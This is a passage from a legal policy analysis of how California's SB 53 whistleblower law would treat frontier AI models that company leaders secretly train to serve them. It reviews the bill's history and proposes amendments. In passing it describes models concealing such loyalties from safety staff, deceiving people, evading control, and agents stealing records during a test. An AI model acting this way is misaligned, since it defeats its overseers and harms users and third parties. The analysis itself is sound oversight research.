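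A coup is not a lawful activity, and one planned by a company's leaders is not an activity of the federal government. The company's lawyer might still argue that this exclusion covers a secretly loyal drone because the armed forces bought and deployed it lawfully. But the danger comes from the loyalty, which the armed forces did not order and do not know about.

The exclusion is more likely to matter if the loyalty favours a federal official. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine military robots whose makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. If an official asks for that design, the request may be lawful even though the robots might later obey an illegal order. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from the illegal order rather than the lawful purchase, and might have to judge the limits of presidential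 power, which few engineers could do without a lawyer.

The second provision covers much more of the statute. Under it, SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with" a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. Such a contract could therefore override the ban on retaliation, the duty to follow a safety framework, and the definition of catastrophic risk.

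The words "to the extent" and "strictly" suggest that a court should read the provision narrowly. Suppose a contract with the Department of Defense requires the company to keep a model's training secret. The company can usually obey that term without firing an employee who reports a loyalty, so the term does not strictly conflict with SB 53. If the contract instead requires the company to dismiss anyone who discusses the training with an outsider, the company probably cannot obey both the contract and SB 53, and the employee may lose SB 53's protection for a report to California's Attorney General. Reports to the company's own investigators might still be protected, because those investigators are not outsiders.

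A contract for one military model should not affect whether SB 53 protects reports about the company's public chatbot. The contract's effect is less clear when the company trains a loyalty into a general model and then adapts that model for the military. The employee would do better to report the original training, which took place outside the contract, than anything learned from the military version.

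This provision could help dishonest leaders even if the government acts in good faith. Officials have sound reasons to want strict secrecy around a military model, and the company leaders who agree to that secrecy may be the only people who know it also hides a loyalty. The contract does not have to mention the loyalty. Since SB 53 does not prohibit loyalties, the terms that matter are those on who may speak to whom.

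SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. An employee who learned about the loyalty from classified documents could not safely send them to a state official, because federal law restricts who may receive them. A federal inspector general with the right clearance might be the only practical recipient, but inspectors general are part of the executive branch, so the employee would again face the problem of reporting to that branch.

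### How soon such loyalties could work

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that all the dangers they described depended on AI far more advanced than the systems of that time. They meant AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks, which they thought plausible within five or ten years. AI has improved quickly since then, but a secretly loyal model also needs to be in a position to act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, current policy requires a human to stay involved when the US military uses AI in strikes, though gains in speed and reliability encourage commanders to delegate more.

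It is also uncertain whether present methods can produce a broad loyalty, in which a model reliably judges for itself what would serve its principal. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties. Leaders who tried for a broad one too early would take a large risk for little benefit. If the model could not yet pass its loyalty on to its successors, the leaders would have to repeat the crime with each new generation, and each time another employee might notice.

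A hidden loyalty may be easier to detect from inside the company than from outside. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which auditors searched for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The auditors who could examine the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Some employees have the same access as the successful auditors.

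These doubts are reassuring about the near future, but they make an early report harder to protect. SB 53 requires the danger to be "specific and substantial" and the harm to be foreseeable. Suppose an engineer finds a loyalty in today's model that is designed to pass itself on through three more generations until it reaches the armed forces. The engineer would be warning about a system that nobody has designed yet. The company would say that any coup is speculative and depends on later decisions by other people. The engineer could answer that SB 53 covers the "development" of a model and that the leaders evidently expect the plan to work. A court could reasonably side with the company unless the engineer had evidence of a particular military customer or a date.

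The evidence would be stronger a few years later, but by then there might be nobody to report it. In the scenario that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, AI systems have taken over employees' work, so the chief executive can create the loyalty "without any humans knowing". SB 53 protects employees, but leaders may no longer need them to build a loyal model by the time the danger is specific enough for the danger category.

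## What the legislature narrowed, and which amendments would settle the question

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected some reports that the final law probably doesn't. In July 2025 the bill covered contractors, let an employee add repeated harms together and treated every unauthorised change to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The California Legislature removed these features before passing the bill in September.

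California courts often look at a bill's history when a statute's words are unclear, and they usually treat a deleted provision as good evidence that legislators did not want it in the law. Most of the deletions from SB 53 favour the companies, but the legislature kept the words "or user".

### From the July bill to the final law

SB 53 started as a smaller bill. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists an early version among state proposals to protect AI employees who disclose "critical risks". In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments adding public disclosure duties for the largest AI companies.

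The table compares that July bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it for a 16 July hearing, with the final law.

| | July 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Activities that "pose a catastrophic risk" | A catastrophic risk, but only if it creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety |
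| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | From "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | From a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model can "conduct or assist in" one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft or any "serious or violent felony", with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
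| Evading control | Control of the developer "or user" | The same |
| Unauthorised change to weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit the deception | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

The changes to reportable incidents matter most for hidden loyalties. Suppose a chief executive, without telling the board, has two engineers retrain a finished model to praise a politician. The model hides this from the safety team. Under the July bill, the company would probably have had to report both the unauthorised change and the deception within 15 days, and an employee could have reported the company if it failed to. Under the final law, the company has no incident to report, because the praise injures nobody and does not increase catastrophic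 risk.

The words "scheme, or course of conduct" would also have helped. In the earlier example of twelve attacks by a model, each destroying $100 million of power equipment, an employee could have argued that one order from the leaders made all twelve a single scheme. Now that the legislature has deleted the words that allowed the losses to be added together, it would be hard to persuade a court to do so.

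The final, shorter list of crimes also leaves out arson. The July bill would have covered a model that set fire to a rival's warehouses with little human help, because California classes arson as a serious felony. Under the final law, an employee reporting the fires would have to describe them as a cyberattack, as an assault if people were inside, or as the model evading a user's control.

The July bill would have covered an agent that steals $1.2 billion from a video-game company, but the added requirement of a danger to public health or safety excludes that case. Wiener may not have seen this as a major change, since his statement in the committee's September analysis still described the bill as protecting employees who disclose that a developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". But a court would follow the words of the statute.

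The change in the wording about human involvement is harder to interpret. Legislators replaced "limited human intervention" with a stricter test, so they probably meant to exclude some attacks in which a person plays a real but small part. A likely example is an attack during which an executive reads weekly summaries and can stop the model. The change does not settle whether an order given a year before the attack counts as oversight of it.

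The item on evading control is the part of this history that helps an employee most. Legislators rewrote the items on cyberattacks and crimes but kept the words "or user" in this one. The July bill also required companies to describe how they tested for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user. That list separates evading control from malfunctions, which weakens the argument that the phrase covers only malfunctioning models. But it also separates evading control from misuse, and a company would argue that a loyalty ordered by its leaders is misuse.

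### Contractors and outside auditors

Besides covering contractors, the July bill barred a developer from using a contract to stop a firm that assessed its catastrophic risks, or that firm's employees, from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. It also required independent audits starting in 2030.

The final law has neither provision. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" would not be protected (red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses). A court therefore has almost no room to interpret the law as still covering contractors, even under the rule of liberal construction.

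### Why the bill became narrower

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress had intervened on that bill, an unusual step. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California law might be justified but had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". SB 53 had to satisfy the same governor, and the committee called it "very light-touch".

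The committee said the amendments addressed "opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and they were right that different rules for different industries can confuse people. They also objected to a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Their claim that existing law was enough, for which they cited a California law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, is less convincing for hidden loyalties. A model that sabotages a customer's software does not make the developer's office unsafe, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects employees who report fraud.

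Anthropic supported the bill, telling the committee in a letter that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

None of these arguments concerned leaders who secretly train a model to serve them. The history suggests that legislators wanted a modest law, but it contains no sign that they meant to exempt hidden loyalties.

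Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. In December, Winshell (2025) wrote in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" fairly describes what SB 53 offers an outside auditor, but it is too harsh a word for what the law offers an employee who can show that the company ignored its own safety framework.

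### What the committee did not discuss

In September the committee did discuss elections, saying that people had already tried to influence them with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). It also described an experiment in which researchers secretly placed chatbots on Reddit to change users' minds. One chatbot claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The committee warned that such manipulation could "undermine democratic institutions" if done at scale.

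The committee also discussed deceptive models. It described a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle designed to block bots, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. But in all the committee's examples, either a person misuses a model openly available to them or the model misbehaves on its own. The analysis does not discuss a company's leaders training a secret objective into a model. The closest it comes is Dan Hendrycks's warning that whoever controls powerful AI might use it to silence critics and spread propaganda, but that warning does not mention hiding an objective inside a model.

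The legislature's silence on elections is better evidence of its intent than its silence on hidden loyalties. Legislators had read about election manipulation and left it out of the definition, so a court could reasonably infer that they did not want the danger category to cover it. They cannot have rejected hidden loyalties if nobody raised them, and courts regularly apply statutes to situations that legislators did not foresee. A loyal model that gives its principal expert help with a nerve agent falls within the item on weapons, whether or not legislators imagined such a case.

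No committee or sponsor explained the words "or user", which still weakens the case of an employee who relies on them. The legislature's findings offer only general help. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), they endorse "targeted interventions", which a company could cite against a broad reading, but also mention a wish to "protect consumers", which an employee could cite for one.

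### Proposals after the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to change SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Only days remained in the legislative session, and the legislature did not make the change.

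An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September, published by the State of California, directed the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on possible changes to the state's AI laws. One would define critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. Another would place independent auditors inside AI companies.

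The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, describes its main recommendations on incidents and whistleblowers:

- expand the reporting of AI safety incidents to government agencies
- give companies 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days
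- extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees

The shorter deadline would help employees as well as the state. An employee who wants to report a hidden incident as a violation must wait until the deadline passes, and the change would cut that wait from about two weeks to two days.

Protecting contractors would help people who label training data and, depending on the wording, outside auditors. Auditors may need the protection. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Former employees have no job to lose, but a company could still threaten to enforce a confidentiality agreement against them.

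None of this would change what a person may report. A contractor who found that a model flattered the chief executive would still need evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation. The Governor of California also announced a recommendation for independent testing throughout training, which might uncover some loyalties if the testers could see the training data. He did not mention hidden loyalties in his headline proposals.

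Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. He said he wanted to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", which leaves open what counts as an incident.

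Lost Coast Outpost reports that Attorney General Bonta has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. OpenAI says nobody directed the Hugging Face attack, so the case may not test what happens when leaders give the order.

### Why a loss-of-control definition could miss an obedient model

Suppose a coding agent copies a payroll company's customer records while looking for the answers to a test. Nobody at the developer wanted this, so most people would call it a loss of control. If the chief executive had trained the agent to collect such records, the developer could say it never lost control, even though the payroll company would have suffered the same theft.

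A new definition written around the 2026 break-ins could easily have this gap. It might cover a model that escapes a test environment or acts without its developer's permission, but a model that secretly serves its developer's leaders may do neither.

OpenAI's proposed wording partly avoids the problem because it concerns what the model does to a third party. It would cover the theft of the payroll records no matter who wanted them, and because it says "could," the theft would not have to succeed first. But the wording is about confidential information, so it would not cover slanted answers, and it probably would not cover a flaw that could shut down a substation without exposing any data.

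Legislators could instead define loss of control from the point of view of users and safety staff. A model would be out of control if it secretly did something its user had forbidden, or if it defeated the checks of the people responsible for its safety, even if the chief executive had ordered the behavior. This would make more events reportable, including minor ones such as an agent ignoring a user's instruction and hiding the mistake, so the definition would need a test of seriousness.

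Even a good definition helps only if somebody reports the incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Leaders who ordered a hidden loyalty are unlikely to report it, so in such cases a wider reporting duty would mainly let employees report that failure as a violation.

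### How New York and Illinois differ

OpenAI has supported frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois that have stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web. But stronger duties on companies do not necessarily help someone who reports a model that obeys company leaders.

New York's bill, the RAISE Act, would have helped mainly by protecting more people. The committee compared it with SB 53 in September 2025 and found that the two bills defined risks and incidents similarly, but that New York's protected contractors as well as employees. New York's bill also gave companies 72 hours to report an incident. The governor had not yet acted on the bill at the time of the comparison, so the final law may differ.

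Illinois's general whistleblower statute would change the result more. As quoted by LawAI, it applies when an employee has a "good faith belief" that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". This wording resembles SB 53's danger category but doesn't require a catastrophic risk. An employee who found a planted flaw that could poison a village of 40 people would not have to show that the model was doing one of the three things SB 53 lists, or that the flaw endangered more than 50 people.

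An engineer in San Francisco could not normally rely on Illinois law, but California could copy its wording. That wording would still not cover a hidden loyalty meant to influence an election if it endangered nobody's health or safety.

### Changes that would bring ordered loyalties in

The legislature could amend SB 53 in several ways to cover loyalties ordered by company leaders. The test cases in the table are slanted answers (1), election influence (2), sabotage by a coding model (3), weapons help for the principal (4) and a seizure of power (5).

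| Change | Cases it would help most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make an undisclosed loyalty a reportable incident | All five | Needs exceptions for research and ordinary product choices |
| Require a declaration of any loyalty when a model is released | All five, if the model is released | Misses models that stay inside the company |
| Cover assistance with cyberattacks, as in July 2025 | 3 and some versions of 5 | Brings in more misuse by ordinary customers |
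| Restore "scheme, or course of conduct" | 3 and slow versions of 5 | Companies may face arguments about adding up unrelated harms |
| Lower the harm threshold, for example to one death | 3, 4 and violent versions of 5 | More reports about ordinary accidents |
| Remove catastrophic risk from the danger category, as in Illinois | 3, 4 and violent versions of 5 | More disputes about what counts as dangerous |

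The last four changes would do little for cases 1 and 2. A chatbot that secretly favours a candidate may injure nobody, so reducing the required number of victims from 51 to one would make no difference. To cover those cases, the law would have to address the concealment itself.

The legislature could do this by requiring companies to report a new kind of incident: training a frontier model to serve a particular person or organisation and hiding this from users or from the staff responsible for safety. If the company failed to report it by the deadline, an employee could report that failure without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

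The exceptions are the difficult part. Researchers such as Lamerton and Roger deliberately train models with hidden loyalties to test whether audits can find them. An exception for unreleased research models would make sense as long as the safety team knew about them. Commercial choices are harder to exempt. A shopping assistant might quietly rank its developer's products first, and a state emergency office has little reason to investigate that. But if the law excluded all promotion of the developer's interests, leaders would describe a loyalty that served them as one that served the company.

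A less burdensome amendment would require developers to declare whether they have trained a model to favour any person, company, party or government. SB 53 already makes every frontier developer publish a new model's intended uses when it releases the model, and the legislature could add the declaration to that disclosure. A developer that hid a loyalty would then violate the transparency chapter on the day of release, whatever the loyalty made the model do. An honest company would have little extra work, though staff would need to ask what every team had trained the model to do. For models used only inside the company, the legislature could require the same declaration in the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the state.

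For cases 3 to 5, restoring parts of the July bill is a reasonable alternative. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators could add assistance with cyberattacks to that definition alone. Employees could then report more dangers, and companies would not have to rewrite their published safety frameworks. The trade groups would probably repeat their objection that subjective terms make it hard to know which reports the law protects. That drawback seems small when the protected reports go to government authorities and people inside the company.

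Two smaller amendments would remove much of the doubt about leaders' orders. Under the first, an officer's order would authorise a change to a model only if the company had followed its own approval procedures. This would slow companies somewhat in emergencies, though they could write an emergency procedure in advance. The second would protect employees who report that a company is about to violate the law, as well as those who report that it already has. Some of these reports would concern plans that leaders later dropped, but employees could report a planned loyalty before it was built into a model.

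### Whether federal law threatens SB 53

Congress could override SB 53, and the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI. But The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked in August, and Newsom was still criticising the lack of federal rules in November. For now, SB 53 remains in force.

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on keeping models contained. If Congress passes a national law, employees will need to check whether it overrides only state rules on AI models or also state whistleblower protections. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states may exceed, which would leave room for the amendments above.
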